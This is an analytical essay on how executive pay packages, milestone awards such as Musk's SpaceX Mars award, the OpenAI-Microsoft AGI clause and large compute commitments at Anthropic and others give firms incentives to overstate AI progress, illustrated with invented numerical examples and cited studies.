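An invented example shows how much the vesting pattern matters. A firm's shares trade at 100, and its chief executive learns that the next model is a disappointment. If the chief executive discloses this, the price falls to 40 and stays there. If the chief executive conceals it, the price stays at 100 until someone discovers the concealment, then falls to 25. The chance of discovery is 30% each year. The example ignores interest and legal penalties.

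A share that vests in one year has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 25 = 77.5 with concealment and 40 with candour. If the share vests in *n* years, its expected value with concealment is 25 + 75 × 0.7ⁿ.

| Years until the share vests | Chance that the news is still hidden | Value of concealing | Value of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 77.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 49% | 61.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 34% | 50.7 | 40 |
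| 4 | 24% | 43.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 17% | 37.6 | 40 |

With five-year vesting, candour pays the chief executive more than concealment only if the shares come from a one-off grant. If the chief executive has received an equal grant every year, one block of shares vests in each of the next five years. Concealment is then worth an average of 54.1 per share, so the chief executive hides the news again. The company could threaten to cancel unvested shares if it discovers the concealment, which would lower the average to 38.8 and make candour slightly better. This threat does not work in the model of Benmelech and colleagues, because the chief executive can put off discovery for many years.

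The chance of discovery matters just as much. If it is 10% a year instead of 30%, a share that vests in five years is worth 69.3 under concealment, and vesting would have to take more than 15 years to make candour the better choice. Investors might discover a false claim about sales within months, but a misleading claim about how close a firm is to AGI could go undetected for far longer because nobody has agreed on what would disprove it.

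### What executives do when their shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) looked at how many of a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest in each quarter. Boards had mostly set these amounts several years earlier, so they were unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Comparing executives by how many shares they own would be a poor test of these ideas, because an executive who expects good news may choose to keep more shares. The sample had 26,724 observations, each covering one chief executive of a listed US company for one quarter from 2006 to 2010.

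When more of their shares vested, chief executives sold more shares and their companies invested less. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting shares was associated with $140,000 in extra share sales and a yearly decline in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. For a medium-sized company in the sample, that decline was about $1.8 million a year. Cutting research raises profits immediately, and any harm appears later.

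Companies also issued optimistic profit forecasts more often in these quarters, but did not issue pessimistic ones more often. An optimistic forecast raised the share price by about 2.5%, and chief executives made two-thirds of their share sales for the quarter within the next 20 trading days. The gain was modest, at roughly $24,000 on an average sale of $958,000.

Edmans and colleagues found some evidence against two other explanations for the spending cuts, that companies were cutting waste or that boards had timed the vesting for periods when they expected few good projects. Other measures of efficiency did not improve, the result held for shares granted at least two years before, and investment partly recovered in later quarters. But they could not tell whether any particular project was worth doing, so the study is better evidence that vesting changes executives' behavior than that it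 harms shareholders.

The study also does not apply neatly to frontier AI firms, which have committed record sums to computing power instead of cutting back. The motive could be the same if AI investors reward ambitious spending more than quick profits, but the study did not test this.

Its findings on optimistic forecasts apply more directly. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in publicity. Chief executives released 20% more discretionary news (news they could choose whether to announce) in months when their vesting schedules suggested that they would sell shares. Only positive news increased, and the share price rose temporarily. An executive can profit in this way without saying anything false, by choosing when to announce a true result.

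Share-based pay is also associated with outright misreporting. In *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007) studied companies that had to correct their accounts after the 1990s boom. Misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive held a very large amount of in-the-money options, which would make a profit at the current share price. According to draft figures that Jensen quotes, chief executives at 100 companies that corrected their accounts held an average of $30.1 million in such options, compared with $2.3 million at 100 similar companies that had not.

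The misreporting may have caused part of that gap, since inflated profits raise the share price and therefore the value of the options. Jensen wanted to see whether, among all companies, those with more share-based pay were more likely to correct their accounts. Other research is mixed. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite a study that found no link between accounting fraud and an executive's total shareholding, and suggest that what matters is how much the executive expects to sell soon.

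*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China, extends this reasoning to AI. It argues that managers whose pay depends on short-term share prices have a strong incentive to tell cheap stories about AI instead of making slow, expensive investments. This explanation is theoretical, and the accounting studies support it only indirectly.

### When high prices may be reasonable

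The main objection to applying Jensen's argument to AI is that high share prices may reflect rational learning about a new technology. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed how such prices could soar and then crash even when investors are rational. At first nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and investors learn from firms that use it on a small scale. Good results push those firms' shares up. But as the whole economy prepares to adopt the technology, its risks start to affect everyone, and investors can no longer avoid them by diversifying. They demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. In hindsight this looks like a bubble, but investors could not have predicted the fall.

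Gutierrez and Ready dispute this explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (2026). They reran the original model with its baseline figures and found that prices crash only if the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. If it can adopt at any time, prices rise steadily. The model also requires profits to look better as prices fall, but in the dot-com crash technology firms' profitability fell along with their share prices. In the recent AI boom, prices and profitability have risen together.

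This weakens one rational account of booms and crashes, but it does not show that AI shares are overvalued. Gutierrez and Ready, citing earlier work by Pástor and Veronesi, note that uncertainty about growth can also make a share more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share will pay 1 next year and investors require a 10% return. If the payment then grows by 5% a year for ever, the share is worth 20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, an average of 31.25. Uncertainty has raised the price by more than half. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price will fall by 60%, although nobody lied or made a mistake.

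Statistical tests cannot settle whether speculation has inflated AI share prices. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with a new technology and no speculation, and a widely used test wrongly reported a bubble at least 93% of the time. When they adjusted the test to allow for technological progress, it still found a bubble in dot-com shares from December 1999 to March 2000, but not in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the rally was free of speculation, because a boom can itself increase the investment and patents they used to measure progress. They also found warning signs for Tesla and Apple in their firm-level results. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in those years, so the test provides little evidence about them.

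The objection weakens Jensen's argument more than it weakens the pay model. His argument starts from overvalued shares, which may be impossible to recognise in time. In Benmelech and colleagues' model, investors are rational and pay a fair price given what they know, and the problem arises when the chief executive learns something they don't. The objection and the pay model are compatible, and Veronesi helped to develop both. Even if AI firms' share prices are reasonable, their executives may still gain by keeping quiet about a disappointing AI model.

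### Founders who believe their own forecasts

A founder who sincerely expects AGI soon does not fit the model, because they have no bad news to hide. Jensen thought optimism could help an overvaluation grow, and that honest managers later turned to fraud because they feared the crash. He added that deluded managers would eventually do similar damage, because they cannot deliver what investors expect either.

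Longer vesting does little to restrain leaders who believe their own optimistic claims. In the invented example, a founder who is sure that the next model will succeed does not expect the price to fall to 40, and is happy to wait five years. Paying mostly in shares may also fill a company's senior posts with optimists, because it appeals most to people who expect the price to soar. This indirect effect is plausible, but the vesting studies did not test it.

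The model fits statements about a company's present better than it fits forecasts. One such statement is Amodei's in October 2025 about Anthropic's code. Owning shares gives executives a motive to exaggerate in both cases, but they can only conceal facts that already exist. There is no evidence that Amodei's shareholding influenced what he said.

The model also assumes that a chief executive who gets caught loses the job. Musk's control of SpaceX removes that threat, so he would have less to lose from concealment than the chief executive in the model.

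### Private firms and company-run share sales

Until a firm lists its shares, its staff can usually sell only when the company organises a sale, at a price it has agreed with investors. They therefore profit from inflated expectations only at a sale, when they can gain a great deal, so the temptation to exaggerate should be strongest in the months before one. It may even be stronger than at a listed company, because managers can schedule a sale to follow a successful product launch, whereas vesting dates depend on grants made years earlier.

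The buyers are often large investors who can ask for confidential data, which makes concealment harder. But private firms lack the short sellers whom Jensen wanted boards to consult. A company-wide sale also gives engineers who know of a model's failures a reason to say nothing until they have sold. Jensen believed that many promising dot-com start-ups had failed because they received too much money too quickly, and he called for research into how overvaluation affects private firms. The vesting research doesn't address this question because its data come from listed companies.

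## Contracts that pay out on distant or undefined goals

Ordinary share awards vest over time, while milestone awards vest only when the company reaches stated targets. In principle, milestone awards pay executives for results instead of expectations, but in practice that depends on what triggers the payment and who certifies that the company has reached the target. The same questions apply to contracts between companies. For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

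### A million people on Mars

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Elon Musk a billion restricted shares, which he cannot sell until they vest. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), they are divided into 15 equal tranches, each with its own target for the company's total market value, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. No tranche vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A second award, of 302 million shares, combines market-value targets of $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion with a requirement to build enormous data centres in space. Musk must still work for SpaceX when its board certifies success, but there is no time limit, as *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026) points out.

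Requiring both conditions matters because a company's market value can rise on expectations alone. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX expected to list at $1.75 trillion, already above the first three targets. Without the second condition, 200 million shares, worth $27 billion at the offering price of $135, could have vested at the listing, but Musk received none of them.

The Mars award gives Musk much less reason to exaggerate than the shares he already owns. Fortune estimated that the award's billion shares could be worth $600 billion or more. Assuming, for illustration, a 1% chance that the colony succeeds, the award is worth about $6 billion on average, before discounting for the decades he might wait. Musk owns roughly 5 billion shares, so he would gain as much from a $1.20 rise in the share price.

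SpaceX is less optimistic about the colony in its accounts than in the rest of its prospectus. The company must start recording the cost of each award once it considers the colony or the data centres probable. At the end of March 2026 it considered both "improbable" and had recorded no expense for either. To value the awards, it assumed a term of 30 years, the midpoint of a range from 10 to 50. This does not make the prospectus dishonest, since a company may pursue a goal it thinks it will probably miss, and SpaceX gave no date for the colony. But an investor who read only the mission statement would not learn that the company considered the colony improbable.

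US accounting rules also give SpaceX a reason to be modest about the Mars colony's prospects. SpaceX valued the shares in the Mars award at more than $90 each when it granted them. Under those rules, the estimate reflects the market-value targets but not the chance that the colony is never established. If SpaceX decided that the colony was probable, it would have to start charging more than $90 billion against its profits over the following years. *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026) reports that its profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $4.4 billion.

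The Mars target is very distant but fairly easy to check, because nobody could convincingly pretend that a million people lived there. The data-centre target is harder to interpret. It requires data centres that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year", but a terawatt is already a rate of energy use. The phrase could mean that the data centres must run at 100 terawatts, or that SpaceX must add 100 terawatts every year. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX says it aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, equal to about a fifth of US power production in 2025. At that pace, it would take 1,000 years to reach a total of 100 terawatts. To add 100 terawatts every year, SpaceX would have to launch 1,000 times as much annually as it aims to.

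SpaceX's board would have to decide what the phrase means, and Musk can elect a majority of that board. Two of the three directors SpaceX named to its pay committee, Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias, had also approved Musk's 2018 award at Tesla. Gracias runs Valor, an investment firm that leases AI hardware to SpaceX. By March 2026, SpaceX had recorded about $9 billion of debt from those leases.

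The board also decides how to adjust the market-value targets after a merger, which increases the company's market value even if neither business improves. It did so when SpaceX bought xAI, and its decision would matter again if SpaceX merged with Tesla, a deal Musk was weighing in October 2026.

SpaceX has set more practical targets for its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen. Some of his share options vest when the cost of carrying a ton to orbit falls by 50%, 80% and 90% from its April 2022 level. Others originally depended on free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. In January 2026 the board replaced that test with adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes the cost of equipment wearing out. SpaceX invested $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $7.7 billion of it in AI. The new target is still easy to check, but it does less to discourage overspending, because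 heavy spending on chips would have delayed Johnsen's payout under the old test and does not under the new one.

### Tesla's awards and the Delaware courts

Tesla has used milestone awards for much longer, so their results are easier to judge.

| Award | Market-value targets | Other condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, ten tranches | Steps of $4 billion, when Tesla was worth $3.2 billion | A product goal for each tranche | Seven tranches had vested by March 2017 |
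| 2018, 12 tranches | $100 billion to $650 billion | One of 16 targets for revenue or adjusted EBITDA for each tranche | All had vested by January 2023 |
| 2025, 12 tranches | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion | One operational target for the first tranche, two for the second, and so on up to 12 | Still open |

When the board approved the 2018 award, Tesla was worth about $59 billion, so the last target required its value to grow elevenfold. Tesla had reached all the market-value targets by June 2022. The operational targets were all financial, and auditors check the figures behind them.

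The 2025 award depends partly on product counts. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, lists a million robots delivered and a million robotaxis in commercial operation among the 12 operational targets. Musk promised more than a million robotaxis for 2020, but repeating that promise would not meet the target. Only eight of the 12 targets concern profit, so he could earn up to four tranches without reaching any profit target if investors valued Tesla at $3.5 trillion. Enthusiasm about robots could greatly help him earn those four.

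The 2018 award led to a long legal fight over whether Tesla's board had really negotiated with Musk. A shareholder sued, and in 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, ruled against Musk and the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) summarises the lower court's findings. Musk held only 21.9% of the votes, but the judge found that he had controlled this transaction. He set the pace of the talks, and the judge found no evidence of "adversarial negotiations" over the size of the award. The directors had not compared the award with pay at similar companies, arguing that no similar company existed, but the judge said that such an extraordinary award made a comparison more important.

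The Chancery court also found that no well-functioning committee of independent directors had approved the award. Shareholders had approved it with 73% of the votes cast, excluding the shares of Musk and his brother, but the court did not consider the vote informed because Tesla had not told them about the directors' conflicts of interest. The shareholder who sued argued that Tesla had also made false claims about how feasible the first three targets were. A board has a motive to exaggerate how hard a target is, because that makes the pay look better deserved.

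The Chancery court cancelled Musk's Tesla award, which had an initial value of about $56 billion. Tesla then put the award to a second vote and sent shareholders a copy of the judgment. Holders of most of the disinterested shares voted for it again, but the court did not change its decision.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the whole award and gave the shareholder $1 in damages. Musk had already done the work. Cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because it could not return both sides to where they had started, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025). The court left open many questions about Musk's control and the directors' independence, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, so it neither endorsed nor rejected the criticism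 of Tesla's board.

The ruling makes a milestone award hard to undo once the executive has met the targets, so any serious challenge needs to come early. An early challenge would be difficult at SpaceX because, as Ervine explains, the Texas company lets shareholders sue on its behalf only if they hold at least 3% of its shares. At the expected listing value, that stake would be worth more than $50 billion. Tesla has moved to Texas too and has the same rule, which its shareholders voted to keep in November 2025.

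Shareholders also approved the 2025 award at that meeting, with about 77% of the votes cast for or against it in favor, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Ehrenpreis won re-election with 65%, the lowest support of the three directors who stood.

### Pay for success, but votes straight away

The best argument for these awards is that an executive who fails gets nothing. Musk's salary at SpaceX is $54,080 a year. Tesla's board told shareholders that Musk would be paid only for "extraordinary performance". It also said it could not risk losing him while companies were racing to bring new AI to market. A Financial Times commentary that Tesla reprinted for the vote called the 2025 award "by no means money for nothing", because the full amount requires $400 billion of adjusted EBITDA and a plan for Musk's succession.

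The results of the 2018 award partly support this argument. Tesla's *2018 CEO Performance Award* reports that shareholders earned a return of about 1,100% after the grant and that a $2.2 billion loss became a $15 billion profit. But Musk already owned enough shares to gain tens of billions of dollars from Tesla's growth, as the Chancery court noted. It is therefore impossible to tell how much harder the award made him work.

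Glass Lewis (2025), which advises funds on how to vote, called the 2025 award "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would shrink other shareholders' portion of the company too much. Investors also objected in a letter published by SHARE (2025), which blamed very high pay and delays to goals such as full self-driving on the board's "relentless pursuit" of keeping Musk. Dilution hurts shareholders mainly if the company succeeds, when they can best afford it, while weak oversight can hurt them whether or not it succeeds.

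Musk can already vote all 1.3 billion of his restricted SpaceX shares, although he has not yet earned them. At ten votes each, they give him 13 billion votes. All the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, together carried 8.2 billion votes in October 2026, based on the share count in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk would control SpaceX without the extra votes, but they let him sell more of his other shares before he loses control. Tesla's 2018 award, by contrast, consisted of options, which carry no votes until the holder uses them to buy shares.

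The history of the data-centre award suggests that Musk values these votes. It began as an xAI award with market-value targets, and he had already earned 25 million Class A shares by reaching the first one. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including those shares, and gave him the 302 million restricted Class B shares instead. The shares he gave up would have been worth $3.4 billion at the offering price, but they carried only 25 million votes, while the new ones carry about 3 billion. He may have had other reasons for the exchange, but Semafor notes that he had complained of having too little say at Tesla.

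Pay tied to a distant goal also attracts attention long before the goal is met. Two days after SpaceX published its prospectus, Bloomberg Law ran the headline *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, suggests that the board may have designed the Mars award partly to generate excitement about the share sale. She bases this on the promotional tone of the prospectus, which mentions Mars 63 times, so her suggestion is reasonable but unproven. Musk has talked for many years about settling Mars, and the board may simply have written his stated ambition into his pay.

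### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended instead on AGI, which might be close but which nobody could define precisely. If OpenAI achieved it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

| Date | What the companies agreed or announced |
|---|---|
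| July 2019 | OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. |
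| February 2026 | The companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. |
| April 2026 | Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and payments between the companies no longer depended on AGI. |

The AGI clause let OpenAI raise money from Microsoft without handing over the technology it cared about most. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, or at least hint that it might, because a declaration would free it from obligations to its largest commercial partner. Microsoft feared an early declaration because it could have lost the access it had paid for just as OpenAI's models became most valuable.

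The $100 billion definition reduced Microsoft's risk, because OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. It also shifted OpenAI's incentive to exaggerate toward future earnings. The systems only had to be able to generate the profits, so an optimistic forecast could have supported a declaration.

Microsoft had mixed motives too. As a large investor in OpenAI, it gained when people thought the models were impressive, but as a customer it lost if they qualified as AGI. Microsoft therefore benefited most from claims that OpenAI's models were extraordinary but still some way short of AGI.

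With the expert panel in place, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. The panel could have publicly rejected a premature declaration, which gave OpenAI a reason for caution. But the process started only if OpenAI made a declaration, so the company could delay it indefinitely. It had not made one when the clause was removed.

The companies dropped the clause for commercial reasons. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would break their existing contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Under the new terms, OpenAI may use any cloud provider but still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

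Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft now gains anything under their contract by claiming or denying that AGI has arrived. This removed one motive for a false declaration, but it also made casual claims less risky. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I think we're there" in September 2026, no panel had to examine the evidence and Microsoft's licence was unaffected. Under the old terms, OpenAI's lawyers might have asked him to be more careful. The timing does not prove that the contract had kept OpenAI quiet, because Brockman was also introducing a much stronger model.

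The change may have affected Microsoft more. The Decoder notes that Microsoft now profits from OpenAI mainly as a major shareholder. Under the old contract, Microsoft had the money, the technical staff and a strong financial reason to dispute a weak claim of AGI. Now it has more to gain from such a claim than from disputing it.

### What makes a milestone checkable

One of the targets in Tesla's 2018 award to Elon Musk was annual revenue of $75 billion. Accounting rules defined revenue before Musk started work on the target, and outside auditors checked the total. The award expired after ten years, so missing the target by then would have been a clear failure. Tesla reported in its annual report for 2023 that it had reached the target. Even the shareholder who was suing to cancel the award accepted that all of its options had vested.

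The $100 billion definition of AGI also contains a number, but it is much harder to check because nobody can directly observe an *ability* to generate profits that do not yet exist. The reported wording includes no deadline for the profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have reached opposite conclusions from the same accounts. A better version might have been "OpenAI's audited profits since 2023 reach a total of $100 billion by the end of 2032".

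That version would be easy to check, but it would measure business success instead of intelligence. A company could pass by running a profitable advertising business, and it could fail if it gave away a brilliant system. To test for AGI itself, OpenAI and Microsoft could have published a list of jobs, the standard a system had to reach in each, and the people who would run the tests, before OpenAI made any declaration. This test would have left out some of what people mean by AGI, but outsiders could have checked the panel's verdict.

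## Spending commitments and the fear of falling behind

Besides pay and contracts, spending commitments give executives a reason to keep expectations high, and this pressure would affect even a chief executive on a flat salary. A frontier AI firm has to order computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. It persuades investors to supply capital by forecasting rapid progress, then commits that capital, and often more, to chips and data centres. It must then grow fast enough to pay for them or raise more money, which takes another persuasive forecast.

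### How a small miss becomes a large gap

A hypothetical firm has revenue of $20 billion this year and expects it to double in each of the next three. It orders computing power worth 60% of its expected revenue and cannot cancel the order. Its other costs are 30% of its actual revenue, so its profit is 10% of revenue if the forecast is right. The table compares that forecast with 80% annual growth, in billions of dollars.

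| Year | Computing bill | Revenue if it doubles | Cash left over | Revenue if it grows by 80% | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 40 | 4 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 48 | 80 | 8 | 64.8 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 96 | 160 | 16 | 116.6 | −14.4 |
| Total | 168 | 280 | 28 | 217.4 | −15.8 |

With growth of 80% a year, the firm still ends up with nearly six times its original revenue. But it is $15.8 billion short instead of having the $28 billion surplus it expected, because its computing bill does not shrink when revenue falls below the forecast.

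The firm now needs investors to fill the gap just after it has disappointed them. If the chief executive learns of the slowdown in the first year, admitting it would make the missing money more expensive, or perhaps impossible, to raise. The chief executive is therefore most tempted to overclaim when the evidence is getting worse. If the firm had the right to cancel 15% of its third-year order, it could eliminate that year's shortfall.

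### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to disclose its commitments when it listed its shares in November 2026. The commitments in this table come from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The third-quarter results and cash come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the proceeds of the share sale come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

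| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | $131.9 billion |
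| New money from the November share sales, after costs | About $117 billion |

Anthropic rents most of its equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

The $900.9 billion total overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that about $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total either could be cancelled or depended on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. The SpaceX contracts, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The contracts with Google,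 Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. Anthropic must pay those three companies a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to Anthropic than it has committed to its suppliers. Most of its business customers pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic was still due about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue, roughly 4% of its minimum payments to those three suppliers. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

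Anthropic can pay next year's bills without a bold forecast about AGI, but a rough calculation suggests it needs years of growth to pay the later ones. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter and Anthropic canceled no commitments, it would take in $288 billion by the end of 2030. Its cash and the November proceeds would bring the total to about $537 billion. After the commitments due by then, $86 billion would remain for salaries and everything else. Those other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a large non-cash charge for donations, and at that rate they would total $96 billion. Anthropic would therefore run short only around the end of 2030, but it would then have no savings and another $449 billion of commitments to meet.

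Dario Amodei described the dilemma at a conference in December 2025. If Anthropic orders too little computing power, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its own forecast. This is sensible, and much safer than the invented firm's plan. But if that forecast is too optimistic overall, the low-growth scenario will be too optimistic as well.

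OpenAI may have committed to spend even more than Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, using a different method from Anthropic's filing. OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. Most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The round equals about a sixth of the commitments AIStockWire counted for OpenAI. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot compare those commitments with audited revenue and cash, as they can for Anthropic.

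### When suppliers invest in their customers

Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google paid about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion for non-voting shares.

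Supplier finance is often ordinary. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the money to buy a tractor, and the farmer repays it from crop sales. The sale is sound if the farmer needed the tractor anyway and the crops bring in enough to repay the loan.

Supplier finance makes demand look stronger than it is when the buyer has no outside customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI firm with no customers, and the firm spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, and the AI firm reports a $10 billion investment from a respected company. Both announcements are true, but nobody has yet paid for anything the AI firm makes. Investors will be misled if they treat the announcements as two independent signs of demand.

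Anthropic's share sale looks much more like the tractor loan. The suppliers paid $83 a share, the same as the public. Even if all $26 billion they invested went back to them, it would cover less than five months of the commitments due the following year, and Anthropic's customers had paid it $17 billion in a single quarter. But the sale made the suppliers' support look larger than it was, because $12.5 billion from Google and AMD replaced funding they had already conditionally agreed to provide.

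Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as IOUs, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can use the IOUs only for this rent. They normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a billion dollars of rent left unpaid for five years would become a debt of $1.56 billion. If Anthropic used the arrangement heavily, Broadcom's rental business would look busy even though Broadcom was funding the rent itself. Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% while it holds so much cash, so the arrangement may matter only if its finances worsen.

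Suppliers also protect themselves by attaching conditions to their funding. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more in stages, as new computing capacity becomes available. Google can delay part of the further funding it has promised if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, so a slowdown in growth could hold up that money just as other investors became nervous. This gives Anthropic another reason to keep its reported revenue growing.

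Commitments also make forecasts look better supported than they are. Amazon's cloud business reported about $578 billion of unfilled orders at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum payments were equal to about 19% of that. Amazon can cite those orders as proof of demand, but Anthropic's part of them rests on Anthropic's own forecast, so an investor who cites both the orders and the forecast is counting one forecast twice. Amazon also gains from its claim on Anthropic's shares, which *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued at $152.8 billion at the offering price, more than the minimum that Anthropic must pay Amazon for computing.

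### Why the largest technology companies keep spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Alphabet's upper estimate had risen from $190 billion in April. These companies have large, profitable businesses to draw on, but Alphabet has also turned to investors, agreeing to sell $10 billion of shares to Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, the Miami Herald reported.

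The executives mainly argue that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater", because Alphabet could find other uses for spare data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw being too slow as the greater risk.

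Pichai's argument was reasonable at the time, and the growth in demand since then has supported it. A company that misses a major change in technology may lose its main business, while one that builds too much loses only part of what it spent. But the argument sets no limit on spending. When Pichai made it, Alphabet was investing about $13 billion a quarter, and the same reasoning would have justified twice that amount, or four times, which is roughly what Alphabet spends now. A board therefore also needs an estimate of how much spare capacity the company could reuse, and how quickly, since AI chips go out of date within a few years.

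Directors may also approve the spending to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why this concern may lead managers to copy one another even when their own evidence points the other way. They assumed that capable managers tend to see the same evidence, and so agree even when it misleads them all, while incapable managers guess and often disagree. A manager who makes a mistake alone therefore looks incapable, while one who makes the same mistake as everyone else may just have been unlucky.

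An invented example applies this to directors. Two companies each decide whether to build a giant data centre, which has an even chance of paying off. Half of all directors are capable and read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The other half guess at random, so they are right 50% of the time. Two capable directors always see the same evidence. The table gives an outsider's estimate, once the result is known, of the chance that a director is capable, assuming all directors follow their own evidence.

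| Result of the director's choice | The other company chose the same | The other company chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

A director who is wrong alone loses most of their reputation, but hardly suffers if a rival company makes the same mistake. Being right alone earns little more credit than being wrong along with the rival. A director who privately doubts a project but sees a rival go ahead is therefore better off voting for it.

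The result depends on capable directors seeing the same evidence. If each saw separate evidence, a mistake would lower the figure to 29% whatever the other company did, so copying would offer no protection. Boards of large technology companies share a lot of evidence, such as public test results and suppliers' forecasts. But they also have private figures on their own customers, which should make copying less attractive.

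Spending totals cannot show whether these boards are herding, because four companies facing the same strong demand would increase their spending together, and so would four rivals that each feared losing customers. At Meta, whether directors are herding may not matter much, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and they could not easily stop him. Better evidence of herding would be a record of directors approving more spending after a rival's announcement even though their own company's figures supported spending less.

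### Boards that want to go faster

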